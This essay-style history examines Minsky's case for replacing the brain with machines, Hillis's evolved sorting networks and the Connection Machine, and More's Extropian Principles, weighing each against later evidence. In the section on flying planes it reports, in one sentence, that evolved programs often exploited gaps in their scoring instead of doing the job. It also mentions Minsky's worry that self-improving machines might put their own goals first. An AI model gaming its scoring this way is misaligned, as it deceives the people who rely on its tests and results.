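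Minsky was right that events in a chip happened millions of times faster than events in a brain cell. But a chip event is one switch changing state, and a thought takes many of these changes. The brain also has around a hundred billion nerve cells working at once. A chip that simulates many cells in turn loses some of its speed advantage, so a machine would think a million times faster only if it had enough fast parts to do all that work at the same time.

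### Does a mind fit on a disc?

Three billion bits is about 400 megabytes, and Minsky pointed out that an ordinary compact disc already held more. He admitted that the experiments were not much like real life, but he saw no reason why painting or skiing should take far more information. Merkle went further and suggested that a machine with human abilities might need little more hardware than people already had, "if only we knew the correct way to organize that hardware".

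Later work supports the low estimate. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits a second in tasks from typing to video games. The record holder in one memory contest studied binary digits for five minutes and recalled 1,467 of them, or about five bits a second. Someone who learned at 10 bits a second, day and night, for 100 years would collect less than four gigabytes, and the human genome would add at most 0.8 gigabytes.

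The brain appears to have room for about ten thousand times as much. The Salk Institute's *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought* reports that synapses come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, so each synapse could store 4.7 bits in its size. A hundred trillion synapses could therefore store roughly 50 terabytes.

One objection is that people learn a great deal that memory tests don't measure. Merkle acknowledged that Landauer did not measure how many bits it takes to learn to ride a bicycle. In Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*, the psychologist Paul Reber makes a similar point about speech, movement and emotion. Zheng and Meister reply that unconscious learning may add surprisingly little. Their example is an experiment in which scientists raised kittens among vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of the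 kittens' visual cortex. If the kittens learned that lines fall within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, they learned about two bits. That reply works for simple statistics of what an animal sees, but it is less convincing for a skill such as skiing, because nobody knows how to count the bits involved.

Landauer clarified what his figure measured in a note titled *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988), his reply to a published response, *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988). He had also speculated that people can retrieve facts so flexibly and creatively because their brains have far more hardware than storage alone would need. If so, a replacement brain with just enough room for the memories might hold all the facts but be unable to do much with them.

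The estimate is also a poor guide to how hard it would be to copy someone. A few gigabytes might be enough to record a person's genes and everything they ever learned, but turning that record into a mind would mean growing the body and living the life again. To copy the finished brain, an engineer would have to read the synapses, where the same content is spread through 50 terabytes in a code that nobody understands.

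### Many methods and no spark

Many philosophers thought a machine would always lack some essential ingredient, such as consciousness or a soul. Minsky had "no patience" with this view and thought all their proofs were circular. He believed that human thinking has many ingredients and that every existing machine lacked dozens or hundreds of them.

Minsky had developed this view in *The Society of Mind* (1986), which describes the mind as a huge collection of simple processes, none of them intelligent by itself. The essay borrows two ideas from the book. The first is that the brain represents the same thing in several ways at once, so when one approach fails it can switch to another. The second is that higher-level processes monitor the lower ones and reformulate the problem when those get stuck. A typical program of the time stored its knowledge in a single form, such as a list of if-then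 rules, and failed when that form did not suit the problem.

Minsky gave an everyday example to the journalist John Horgan, who visited him in 1993 and recounts the conversation in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* (Horgan, 2026). If your television stops working, you first treat it as a physical problem, so you check the plug and perhaps slap the set. If that fails, you treat it as a social problem and look for somebody who can fix it quickly and cheaply.

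Brain injuries were Minsky's best evidence. One injury can take away the names of animals, while another destroys the ability to make long-range plans. If abilities are separable like this, engineers could replace them one at a time without finding a central self. But Minsky did not show that a person's experience would survive the process. He wrote that anyone who saw a machine switch methods when it got stuck would certainly think it was conscious, but this only predicts what onlookers would think. He told Horgan that consciousness was a "trivial" issue, merely a kind of short-term memory.

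### Mind children

Minsky took the phrase "mind-children" from Moravec, who used it as the title of his 1988 book. Moravec compared the machines of the time to newborns that need constant parental care. He expected machines to grow as complex as people within a century and then surpass them. Human culture would pass from one generation of machines to the next, and DNA would be "out of a job". In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of the book, Brad Leithauser described this as a split in the tree of life more basic than the one between plants and animals.

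The phrase suited Minsky because he saw little sense in dividing the future into "us" and "them". Parents do not usually feel defeated when their children outdo them. Minsky held this view strongly enough to call Horgan a racist for remarking that science done by machines would not be human science. Horgan looked for signs that Minsky was joking and found none.

But the phrase blurs two different futures: the longer lives Minsky offered his readers at the start, and the descendants he offered them at the end. A child is a separate person, whereas if surgeons replaced your brain bit by bit and you survived, the result would still be you. If engineers instead built a new mind from scratch, you would still die, though the new mind might be a splendid heir.

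He may have thought the difference small, because he located identity in knowledge and mental processes, which either kind of machine could carry forward. He told Horgan that with a backup copy of himself he could risk taking LSD or converting to a religion. He also said he would love to know how the cellist Yo-Yo Ma feels when playing, but doubted that he ever could, because he would need all of Ma's memories and by then would have become Ma. This fits his view of identity, but it does not settle what happens when a copy and its original both exist. Moravec did imagine such a case. He wanted people who turned themselves into powerful machines to leave Earth, and suggested they might leave behind a copy, altered so that it preferred to stay.

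### Who would want to live for 500 years?

While preparing the essay, Minsky tried out his ideas on several audiences and polled them informally. At least three quarters of them seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. They asked whether 500 years would be boring and what they would do if they outlived all their friends. Minsky suspected that they secretly feared they did not deserve so much time. He found it worrying that so many people were resigned to dying, and wondered whether people who felt they had little to lose might be dangerous.

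Minsky's scientist friends had few such doubts and told him they could use many centuries. His informal polls of people who had just heard him speak cannot show what the public thought. He answered the worry about outliving friends only indirectly, since the friends would also live for 500 years if everyone did.

He took more seriously the objection that old people must die so that the young can clear away their worn-out ideas. He replied that if humanity is near its intellectual limits, new generations of ordinary people will not get past them either. This reply depends on his claim of a plateau, which is the least well supported in the essay. It also overlooks that a society can be slow to accept new ideas long before anyone reaches an intellectual limit, and a scientist who keeps the same post for three centuries would make it slower.

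Minsky was sure the change was desirable. He told Horgan that people are "dressed up chimpanzees" and should dedicate themselves to creating beings smarter than they are. In the essay he argued that we owe our minds to all the creatures that struggled and died during evolution, and that our job is to keep their work from ending in waste. This argument needs an extra premise, since the creatures were not working towards anything. He admitted that no popular system of ethics could settle how many mind-children there should be, what they should know or who should decide. In 1984 he had described the danger that self-improving machines might put their own goals first, but the essay included only a line about taking care with things that can reproduce themselves.

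### The wait for better machines and maps

Minsky gave no timetable in the essay, and he spent his last two decades complaining that artificial intelligence had stalled. In a 2003 speech he said the field had been "brain-dead since the 1970s", according to a Wired News story that Spudboy100 copied to the Extropians' email list in *MINSKY Grumbles* (2003). In MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* (2011), he complained that students were building robots that danced or played soccer without making them any smarter. In the BBVA Foundation's *Marvin Minsky, founding father of artificial intelligence* (2014), he said he still expected machines to become as intelligent as people, but thought the date depended on how many people worked on the right problems. He blamed the delay on money going to short-term applications.

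Minsky misjudged the moment, since neural networks had already transformed image recognition by 2014, and a few weeks after he died in January 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Minsky had built an early neural-network machine in 1951 and helped to prove the limits of simple networks in 1969. He used to complain that no program could tell you that a string can pull something but not push it. Language models now answer such questions easily after training on huge amounts of text, without anyone designing a separate representation for each kind of knowledge. He was probably right that a mind needs many methods, but engineers did not have to build them one by one.

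The BBVA Foundation reported that he also called the large American and European programmes of brain research "a sheer waste of time". His dismissal was odd, because his own plan needs detailed knowledge of synapses. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The researchers had also recorded the activity of tens of thousands of those cells while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare the cells' wiring with their activity. A human brain has nearly 200,000 times as many synapses as their sample.

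Brain implants are further from the millions of electrodes that Minsky imagined. By early 2026, Neuralink had put its device, which has about a thousand electrodes, into some twenty people, mostly so that paralysed patients could control a computer. Zheng and Meister describe implants that decode intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute and intended speech at 62 words a minute. They doubt that better links would let a healthy person communicate much faster than 10 bits a second, because thinking itself is that slow. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to speed up a brain by connecting it to a computer, but less so for Minsky, who wanted to replace the slow parts too.

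Zheng and Meister also judged retinal implants a failure, since every patient had remained legally blind. A newer implant called PRIMA has done better. In a trial published in October 2025, 26 of the 32 patients who completed a year with it had a meaningful improvement in central vision, and many could read letters again. The implant takes over from dead light-sensing cells by stimulating the healthy cells behind them. This is similar to Minsky's proposal for replacing worn-out parts, but the implant covers only a small patch of the retina.

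## Hillis: growing programs that nobody designed

Hillis studied artificial intelligence under Minsky at MIT and lived in Minsky's basement for a while. He first assumed that engineers could build a mind one part at a time. In 1995 he still thought this possible in principle, but he guessed it would take three hundred years, and he wanted to finish in his lifetime. He proposed instead to let programs evolve inside a computer, and accepted that nobody, including him, would understand the result.

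### A computer built like a brain

Ordinary computers of the early 1980s did one thing at a time, so the more facts a program held, the longer it took to search them. People do not slow down like this as they learn. Hillis noticed that brain cells are far slower than transistors, and concluded that the brain keeps up because so many of them work at once. He designed a computer with 65,536 simple processors that could send each other messages, and in 1983 he started Thinking Machines to build it. He called the computer the Connection Machine because linking the processors was the hardest part.

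Many experts thought the extra processors would be wasted. They relied on Amdahl's law, under which N processors can speed up a job by a factor of at most 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N), where s is the share of the job that has to run step by step. If s is 5 percent, 65,536 processors are just under 20 times as fast as one. Hillis told the podcaster Tim Ferriss, in *Legendary Inventor Danny Hillis (Plus Kevin Kelly)* (2024), that he could not find the flaw at the time but trusted the brain as a counterexample. He later saw that the law assumes people will use a bigger computer on the same problem. In practice they use it on a bigger problem, and the part that can run in parallel usually grows much faster than the rest.

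For some years the company's machines were the fastest in the world. Most of the work was scientific computing, and Hillis admitted in 1995 that it had distracted him from the thinking machine. His staff also tried neural networks. In Tamiko Thiel's *Danny Hillis interview* (2016), he described demonstrations in which the computer recognised a hammer or a pair of pliers as pretty crude. The company failed in 1994, and Hillis blames bad management, including his own.

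In August 1992 Thinking Machines held a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine That Thinks". According to Vinge, the participants generally agreed that a mind could run on something other than a brain and that algorithms were central to it, but they disagreed about hardware. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years (2002 to 2032). One minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another held the view of nerve cells that worried Vinge, which could make the gap as large as a factor of ten billion. Because the two minorities differed by a factor of up to ten million, the majority's agreement was weaker evidence than it might seem.

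Hillis later told Thiel that neural networks learned to tell cats from dogs only when they had much more data and ran thousands of times faster than on the biggest Connection Machine. The optimists of 1992 had expected a thousandfold increase to be enough for a whole mind.

### Why not build the parts?

Hillis described how an engineering project to build a mind would go. Minsky would draw a vision box, a reason box and a grammar box. Tomaso Poggio of MIT would take the vision box and ask for a depth box and a colour box, and the depth team would want one box for focus and another for comparing the two eyes. Tens of thousands of people would design modules, and would have to agree beforehand on how the modules fitted together. Hillis doubted that the brain divides up so neatly, because the parts of living things affect each other across any such divisions.

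He did not explain how he arrived at three hundred years, so the figure means little more than "too long for me". His view of the brain is also hard to reconcile with Minsky's evidence that an injury can remove one ability and leave the others intact. Hillis later moved some way towards the modular view. In Web of Stories' *Nature*, recorded in October 2016, he suggested that evolution, much like an engineer, develops modules with stable boundaries, so that one can improve without disrupting the others. Otherwise, he thought, evolution would take far too long to find useful combinations of genes. If he is right, the case against modules is weaker than it looked in 1995, though with evolution people still would not have to decide where the boundaries go.

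### How to breed a program

Hillis's example was a program that puts words in alphabetical order:

1. The computer generates a hundred million random sequences of instructions.
2. It runs them all and scores each one by how well it sorts. None can sort at first, but one may happen to put two words in the right order.
3. It keeps the best tenth and deletes the rest.
4. The survivors reproduce in pairs, and each child gets some subroutines from one parent and some from the other.
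5. The computer adds a few random mutations.
6. It scores the new generation and repeats the process, in some cases for hundreds of thousands of generations.

The programmer decides what the program should achieve, but not how it does so. Each generation took a few milliseconds, so the whole process could finish in minutes or hours. Hillis said he ended up with a perfect sorting program that was more efficient than any he could have written, but that he could not tell how it worked.

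Sorting suits this method because a computer can score an attempt almost instantly. A mind is much harder to score. If a fair test of a candidate's intelligence took an hour, 300,000 generations would take 34 years, even if the computer tested all the candidates in each generation at once. Hillis also thought that a thinking machine would have to grow up among people, as a child does, so each test would take even longer.

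### The sorting experiment

Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, tried the method on sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers in two positions if they are in the wrong order. Five comparisons are enough to sort four numbers: positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and 2 and 3. Applied in that order, they turn 4 2 3 1 into 2 4 3 1, 2 4 1 3, 1 4 2 3, 1 3 2 4 and finally 1 2 3 4.

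Shorter networks are faster, and computer scientists had competed for years to find the shortest one for sorting 16 numbers. Bose and Nelson conjectured in 1962 that nobody could improve on 65 comparisons, but someone found a shorter network within two years.

| Network for 16 numbers | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Bose and Nelson, 1962 | 65 |
| Batcher, and separately Floyd and Knuth, 1964 | 63 |
| Shapiro, 1969 | 62 |
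| Green, 1969 | 60 |
| Hillis's simulated evolution, without parasites | 65 |
| Hillis's simulated evolution, with parasites | 61 |

Hillis gave each of his 65,536 networks two lists of 60 comparisons, like the paired chromosomes of an animal. Where the lists agreed, the network made one comparison, and where they differed it made both, so each network had between 60 and 120 comparisons. The computer scored the networks on a random sample of test cases and let the better half breed with near neighbours on a grid. About one site in a thousand mutated. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 comparisons, which only equalled the record of 1962.

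The population would get stuck on a decent design that it could not improve without first making it worse. The tests had also become too easy. After a few generations, almost every network passed almost all of them, so the scores no longer showed which networks were better.

Hillis dealt with both problems by letting the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test cases, and its score was how many of them the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. When a flawed design became common, the parasites that exposed its flaw multiplied, which gave rarer designs a chance. Each network also needed fewer tests. These runs did not get stuck even after tens of thousands of generations, and the best network had 61 comparisons, one more than Green's.

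That is impressive for a process that used no theory of sorting, but Hillis did help it. He started all the networks with the 32 comparisons that open most of the best human designs. He also chose lists of 60 comparisons because Green's network has 60, so evolution could match the record but had almost no way to beat it. There were still about 10^58 ways to fill the other 28 places on a list, since each could hold any of the 120 pairs of positions out of 16, and a run of 5,000 generations tries only about 330 million networks.

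The account in *The Third Culture* sounds more impressive. It describes programs that evolved "from nothing" and were better than any Hillis could write. He may have had other runs in mind, but in the published experiment evolution started from human work, and its best result was slightly worse than a human's.

Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, credits Hillis with introducing co-evolution to the field but criticises him for measuring so little. For example, Hillis did not report how many runs he made, so nobody can tell how much luck contributed to his result of 61. Later researchers found that parasites can be too effective. If every network fails every test, they all get the same score and selection cannot favour the better ones. The experiments in *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002), which also evolved sorting networks,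 suggest that milder parasites can produce better results.

*Some comments on the structure of the best known networks* (2018) still gives Green's 60 as the best figure, though computer searches had by then found other networks of that size. *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Pulsation* (2019) credits evolution with many of the recent advances in sorting networks.

Outside sorting, the method found modest use. U.S. News & World Report (1998) described how Deere & Co. bred daily schedules for its assembly lines. But *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* concludes that after thirty years such methods had "not swept the engineering world". One reason may be how much design they require. *What Does the Study of Evolutionary Algorithms Contribute to the Design Debate* argues that they succeed only when someone has carefully tuned the conditions and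 the details of the program. Although nobody designed Hillis's network of 61 comparisons, he designed the paired lists, the grid, the parasites and the scoring that led to it.

### Would you let it fly a plane?

Hillis could trust his sorting programs because he could test them. A network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort any input, so 65,536 tests are enough to prove a network for 16 numbers correct. Asked whether anyone should trust an evolved program to fly an airliner, his own answer was that passengers already do, because a similar process produced the pilot's brain, which nobody understands either. He had much less confidence in the aeroplane, which a lot of very smart engineers had designed precisely. He remembered a flight on which Minsky pulled out a card advertising the plane's hundreds of thousands of tiny parts, all working together for the passengers' safety,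 and asked Hillis whether that made him feel confident.

People do trust many things they cannot inspect, but usually because they have long experience of them. Airlines know that pilots get tired or distracted, so there are limits on their hours and a second pilot in the cockpit. Pilots also want to get home alive. A new program has no such record and may fail in ways nobody has seen before. Researchers who breed programs have often found that the winning programs exploited a gap in the scoring instead of doing the job. Hillis was probably wrong about the aeroplane too, since investigators have attributed more accidents to crews than to mechanical faults.

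To make the tests harder, Hillis proposed breeding the flying programs alongside parasites that tried to crash them. This would expose many faults, but only those that can show up in the simulator, and no list of tests covers everything that can happen to a plane. Airlines did soon fly with a part whose shape had evolved in a computer, the turbine of a General Electric engine on the Boeing 777, according to U.S. News & World Report. But engineers can put a turbine on a test stand, and they understand what it is supposed to do.

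In *The Pattern on the Stone* (1998), Hillis explained how engineers normally keep computers understandable. They build simple logic out of switches, and programs out of simple logic, and at each level they can ignore the details of the one below. In the last chapter he described the limits of this approach. He had studied the instructions of his evolved sorting programs and found no simpler explanation of how they worked than the instructions themselves. He thought people would set up the conditions for an artificial intelligence to emerge rather than engineer one in the usual way.

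### Amoebas

"Close to the Singularity" puts the thinking machine at the end of a much longer story. Hillis's argument goes like this:

1. Simple things organise themselves into more complicated ones. Particles formed chemistry, chemistry formed living cells, cells formed bodies, and bodies formed societies with language.
2. These steps come faster and faster. The first took a billion years and the next a hundred million, and now things change within decades.
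3. Technology speeds itself up, because fast computers help people to design faster ones.
4. The next step will therefore come soon, probably within our lifetimes. It may be thinking machines, or telecommunications may merge people into "a global organism".
5. People cannot understand what is coming, just as a single cell could not understand a body.

The second claim does not survive a look at the dates.

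| Step | Rough date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Particles form atoms | 380,000 years after the Big Bang | 380,000 years |
| Chemistry forms life on Earth | At least 3.5 billion years ago | About 10 billion years |
| Cells form animals | 600 million years ago | About 3 billion years |
| Animals form societies with language | Perhaps 100,000 years ago | About 600 million years |
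| Telecommunications link societies | The 1840s | About 100,000 years |

The intervals shrink after the origin of life, but Hillis's list begins with particles, and its second interval is far longer than its first. The step from cells to animals also took about three billion years, some thirty times as long as his hundred million. Someone who wanted a smoother trend could start the list later and split that step in two by adding the first complex cells, which appeared about 1.8 billion years ago. Hillis probably did not pick his steps to deceive anyone, but one of them includes the telegraph, while none includes photosynthesis. People remember recent history in more detail, so almost any list of this kind will seem to speed up towards the present.

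His own simulations are another reason for caution. Hillis reported in a March 1988 draft, *Punctuated Equilibrium Due to Epistasis in Simulated Populations*, that populations under steady pressure can change in sudden jumps when many genes interact. If so, the gaps between a few past jumps are a poor guide to the date of the next one.

The third claim is true but limited. Engineers had long needed computers to design chips too complicated to draw by hand. Hillis added that evolved programs were helping to make faster computers, but he gave no example. As with Vinge's runaway, the speed of progress depends on how much of the work still has to wait for people. In 2016 Hillis told Thiel that the speed of human understanding still more or less limited progress. He expected this to change once machines could learn how to learn better, a prospect he found "legitimately frightening".

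The comparison with cells leaves open what would happen to people. The cells of a body cooperate largely because they share the same genes, whereas people and machines share no genes. Most single-celled organisms never joined a body, and they are still thriving. In *What is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas (2025) uses a similar comparison more hopefully. He expects human thinking to find a new role, much as some ancient microbes did when they became parts of larger cells.

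Hillis has since come to think that the change may already be under way. In *Emergences*, he describes AI as a higher level of organisation that people will have trouble noticing because they expect something like the golem of Jewish legend. In a talk published by Edge, he cites corporations and nation states as examples of intelligences that are in some ways far more powerful than people and have developed goals of their own. This is a useful warning about machines, but it makes his 1995 forecast harder to test. States have existed for some five thousand years, and if they count, the singularity can hardly be called sudden.

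### The shrinking future and the clock

When Hillis was a child, people talked about what would happen by the year 2000. In the 1990s they still did, and he said the future had been "shrinking by one year per year" all his life. He thought people had stopped planning for their grandchildren because they expected their grandchildren's world to be too different.

Hillis responded by proposing a mechanical clock that would run for 10,000 years. Kelly published the proposal in Wired, and the writer Stewart Brand helped set up the organisation that became the Long Now Foundation. A prototype started running on the last day of 1999. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, later backed the full-size clock, which is deep in the mountains of West Texas, according to Michel's *Danny Hillis and the Machines That Think*.

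Hillis first treated the clock as a problem of materials and mechanics. Then he worked for Disney, where he learned to think about what visitors would feel, and decided that the clock would last only if people cared about it. The clock therefore shows the time of the last visit until someone winds it, and then it catches up with the present. Visitors can take home a rubbing of the date.

This is an odd project for someone who expected the world to become incomprehensible within a few decades. The project and the prediction are consistent if the clock is only meant to make people think further ahead, since they can do that without knowing what will happen. But Hillis told Ferriss that he expects people to see the clock at the end of its 10,000 years and decide what to do with it. That future is much calmer than the one in his 1995 chapter, where he compared people to amoebas and said that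 something else would succeed them.

### Evolved programs and trained ones

The language models of the 2020s resemble what Hillis expected in several ways. Their makers specify a goal, start with random numbers and let a computer make small changes until the results are good. Nobody fully understands how the finished model works. Training runs on thousands of processors at once, many of them graphics chips that Hillis calls "little Connection Machines".

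The search works differently, however. In Hillis's method a program gets a single score, which does not show which of its instructions were at fault. A neural network learns by changing the strengths of its connections, and Geoffrey Hinton explained in WBUR's *The 'Godfather of AI' says we can't afford to get it wrong* (2025) that the basic problem is deciding which to increase and which to decrease. Gradient descent solves this by calculating whether increasing or decreasing the strength of each connection would reduce the error. A single example can therefore improve billions of connections at once, whereas evolution depends on lucky mutations. Hillis mentioned gradient descent in his sorting paper as another way of searching. He had even designed the Connection Machine with neural networks in mind, but in his 1995 chapter he promotes evolution and never mentions neural networks.

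He was more accurate about culture. In his story "The Songs of Eden", he imagined monkeys that copied each other's grunts. The catchiest grunts spread, and the monkeys' brains became better at telling them apart. Grunts that were useful to the monkeys spread further, until the grunts had grown into human culture. Hillis predicted that people might make intelligent machines in a similar way, by building a powerful enough computer and infecting it with human culture. He did not know where the culture would come from, and the internet later supplied it. He now describes language models as "human intelligence on an artificial substrate".

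When he spoke to Ferriss in December 2024, he thought the models were still mostly imitating. He compared them to his granddaughter, who could chat with an electrician by using the right words without knowing what electricity was. He expected this to change within a year, and the models have since gone well beyond imitation. He also thought people were overestimating the AI of the day and underestimating what would come later, and that it might be easier to make an intelligence than to understand one.

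## More and Vita-More: people remaking themselves

More shared Hillis's enthusiasm for order that nobody designs. In *Order Without Orderers*, an essay for the seventh issue of Extropy, he imagined an artificial ecosystem whose makers let new forms of life evolve without knowing what they would get. But he most wanted to improve people. He and Vita-More expected human beings to lengthen their lives, sharpen their minds and redesign their bodies until the word "human" no longer fitted. Intelligent machines would help them do this and eventually become part of them.

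Vinge had called a similar route intelligence amplification, and mostly asked whether it would work sooner than AI. Max More was more interested in why anyone should want to take that route and how they should live in the meantime.

### What More meant by transhumanism

In his 1990 essay, More defined transhumanism as any philosophy of life that seeks to carry the evolution of intelligent life "beyond its currently human form and human limitations" through science and technology, guided by "life-promoting principles and values". When members of the email list later proposed other definitions, he repeated his own in *Re: Definitions for Transhumanism* and said there was no point in a new one unless somebody found a fault in the old one.

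By this definition, a transhumanist must want people to change and have some idea of which changes are good; predicting change is not enough. In 1998 More offered a second definition without the values, in *Defining "transhumanism", a new suggestion*. He defined transhumanism there as the view that people can extend their lives, increase their intelligence and redesign themselves "in the next couple of centuries", a longer period than the roughly thirty years in which Vinge had predicted superhuman intelligence.

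More's later chapter *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* explains how transhumanism differs from ordinary humanism. Humanists try to improve people through education and culture, while transhumanists also want to change human biology. More considered human nature one point on an evolutionary path and thought people owed it no loyalty. Posthumans would not age or fall ill, would think far better than people and could choose the form of their bodies. He did not expect them to be perfect or free of conflict. In *From Human to Posthuman* he complained that the stories of Icarus, Frankenstein and the Tower of Babel all teach people to accept their limits.

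Max More was right that a limit is not good just because it is natural. But that doesn't show that any particular change would be an improvement, so he still needed a way to tell good changes from bad ones.

### The Extropian Principles

*The Extropian Principles* were More's attempt to supply one. Tom Bell coined "extropy" as a play on entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. The January 1996 version of the *Principles* (More, 1996) defined it as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity and growth. Nobody could measure all of these on one scale, and More later called the word a metaphor.

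He first published the Principles in 1990 and went on revising them until 2003. The biggest revision was *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (1998).

| January 1996 | 1998 | What More wanted people to do |
|---|---|---|
| Boundless Expansion | Perpetual Progress | Seek more intelligence and an unlimited lifespan, and settle space |
| Self-Transformation | Self-Transformation | Keep improving body, mind and character, and experiment on themselves |
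| Dynamic Optimism | Practical Optimism | Expect good results and work for them, without waiting for God or the state |
| Intelligent Technology | Intelligent Technology | Use science to get past the limits of biology and culture |
| Spontaneous Order | Open Society | Rely on voluntary exchange and oppose central control |
| (none) | Self-Direction | Choose their own values, control their impulses and respect other people's choices |
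| (none) | Rational Thinking | Question every belief, including their own |

Members remembered the five principles of 1996 by their initials, which spell "Best do it so!"

People could follow much of this advice without new technology. In 1996 More recommended meditation, accelerated learning and applied psychology alongside drugs for the brain. He thought people should change their habits first, to be ready when technology let them change their nerves and genes.

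Rational Thinking grew out of a paper More gave at the first Extropian conference, on a theory that the philosopher William Bartley had developed from Karl Popper's work. Bartley held that beliefs are never justified by a foundation, although most theories of knowledge look for one. He thought a rational person simply keeps every belief open to criticism, an approach that suited a document More kept changing.

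Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the email list in 1991, found an old message from that time. He reported in *Re: The Extropian Principles* (1996) that the principles then included Cooperative Diversity but not Intelligent Technology or Spontaneous Order. The early wording was also grander. In a copy of the August 1992 version posted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Extropians seek "personal power" and "infinite existence". The next version, from 1993, replaced "power" with "effectiveness".

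More told the list in *Extropian Principles 3.0* (1998) that he wanted the new text to feel more sober. He explained two of the new names in *Re: v2.5 vs v3.0* (2000). The old name "Boundless Expansion" had sounded to many people like growth for its own sake, with the universe paved over, and "practical" emphasized doing things instead of hoping for them. The member who started that discussion with *v2.5 vs v3.0* preferred the old principles because they were short and had "enough GRIT".

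In the 1996 version of his movement's creed, More wrote that technology was accelerating towards what "some of us" saw as a Singularity, beyond which nobody could accurately foresee life. In the 1998 version he kept the acceleration but cut the Singularity, without explaining why. He also removed uploading. He introduced the new version as a framework that deliberately left out particular technologies and conclusions, which may be the whole reason, though he still listed fifteen technologies in it. But that year he also argued against Vinge that change would come as a gradual surge, so he may no longer have wanted the word "Singularity" in the creed.

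### Who decides what counts as an improvement?

Spontaneous Order was the most political of the principles. A spontaneous order forms when many people follow the same rules and nobody plans the result. In a market, people follow rules about property and use prices as signals. If a copper mine closes, the price of copper rises and thousands of firms use less copper, though few know about the mine. More concluded that no group of experts could gather all the information that prices carry, and that none should try to run an economy.

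He applied the same reasoning to the body. He thought that because nobody knows in advance which alterations will turn out well, people should be free to try different ones on themselves, bear the consequences of the failures and copy the successes. Krieger, Forste and colleagues, in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, compared this to evolution, which needs both variation and selection. They thought conservatives disliked the variation and liberals disliked the selection.

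In 1996 More wrote that people were evolving away from democracy, as they had from feudalism, towards a system of power shared among autonomous agents. Some of his allies were unconvinced by the principle of spontaneous order behind this claim. Hanson told the list in *Re: The Extropian Principles* (1996) that he had trouble grasping why spontaneous order was central. Finney repeated a point from the list's discussion, that in some sense everything that happens is spontaneous, so governments could count as spontaneous orders too. More replied to Finney (1996) that such processes can have results hostile to spontaneous order.

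That August, More announced that he would replace the principle of Spontaneous Order with Self-Ownership. He wrote that few people understood spontaneous order without a background in theory, and that the name might suggest Extropians liked every kind of it. In September he posted a list of what self-ownership included, ranging from free markets and personal responsibility to self-esteem and respect for others. He eventually divided these ideas between two principles, Open Society and Self-Direction. He dropped the remark about democracy and now accepted many kinds of society, provided people could speak freely, experiment and leave.

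The change was substantive. The market argument depends on results, and would fail if regulators chose better than individuals. Under the ownership argument, people may alter their own bodies even if they choose badly. But both arguments work best when the person who takes the risk is the one who suffers from it. That is mostly the case for someone who tries a new drug, but not for someone who builds a self-improving machine or alters genes that their children will inherit. What More told Finney about governments also applies here, because a free market might produce a machine powerful enough to end free markets.

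### Machines as tools and partners

More listed artificial intelligence tenth among the fifteen technologies he expected to speed up the change, after genetic engineering, life extension and better links between brains and computers. He thought people would evolve together with their machines. In 1996 he described the end of this process as people "finally merging with our intelligent technology". In 1998 he wrote of people integrating the technology "into ourselves", which makes it clearer that people would absorb the technology.

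Some Extropians wanted machines to take part in markets. Krieger and colleagues described "agoric computing", in which programs would buy and sell processor time and disk space and hire each other for small jobs. The magazine also ran Finney's article on electronic cash and one by the computer scientist Nick Szabo on contracts that software could enforce. These ideas had more influence in later years than most of what the magazine published, and Finney himself received the first Bitcoin payment in 2009.

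People who took More's route might fall behind the machines they had hoped to merge with, because changes to a brain take far longer to test than changes to a program. The Extropians' answer was uploading. Krieger and colleagues expected an uploaded mind to run hundreds or thousands of times faster than a brain. Like Minsky, they wanted to replace the brain gradually, with a tiny computer for each nerve cell, so that a person would never lose consciousness or meet a duplicate.

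More supplied the philosophy for this. He wrote that most transhumanists are functionalists, who believe that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, not by the material it is made of. On this view, a fear of dogs is the state that the sight of a dog sets off and that makes the person cross the road. If artificial parts did the same job as the nerve cells, the fear would remain, and so would the person. Functionalism may be wrong about conscious experience. If it is right, people could think as fast as machines by becoming machines, and the contest between the two would matter much less.

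That depends on whether uploading or AI comes first. Uploading needs either nanotechnology or an extremely detailed scan of the brain, and AI needs neither. By 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and nobody had come close to uploading a person. AI is ahead, though people mostly use it as a tool and partner, as More hoped.

### Vita-More's manifestos

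Vita-More came to the same ideas through art. She was already writing about transhumans, people on the way to becoming posthuman, before she met More, whom she married in the 1990s. Accounts differ on when she began.

| Source | Date given |
|---|---|
| Her post of August 1998 | Transhumanist Art Statement "first written in 1981-82" |
| Her post of October 1998 | The Statement was her definition of transhumanism in 1983 |
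| Extropy Institute's FAQ | Arts Statement, 1982 |
| More's later chapter | A manifesto around 1982, then the Arts Statement in 1983 |
| Her 2023 CV | Transhumanist Manifesto, 1983 |

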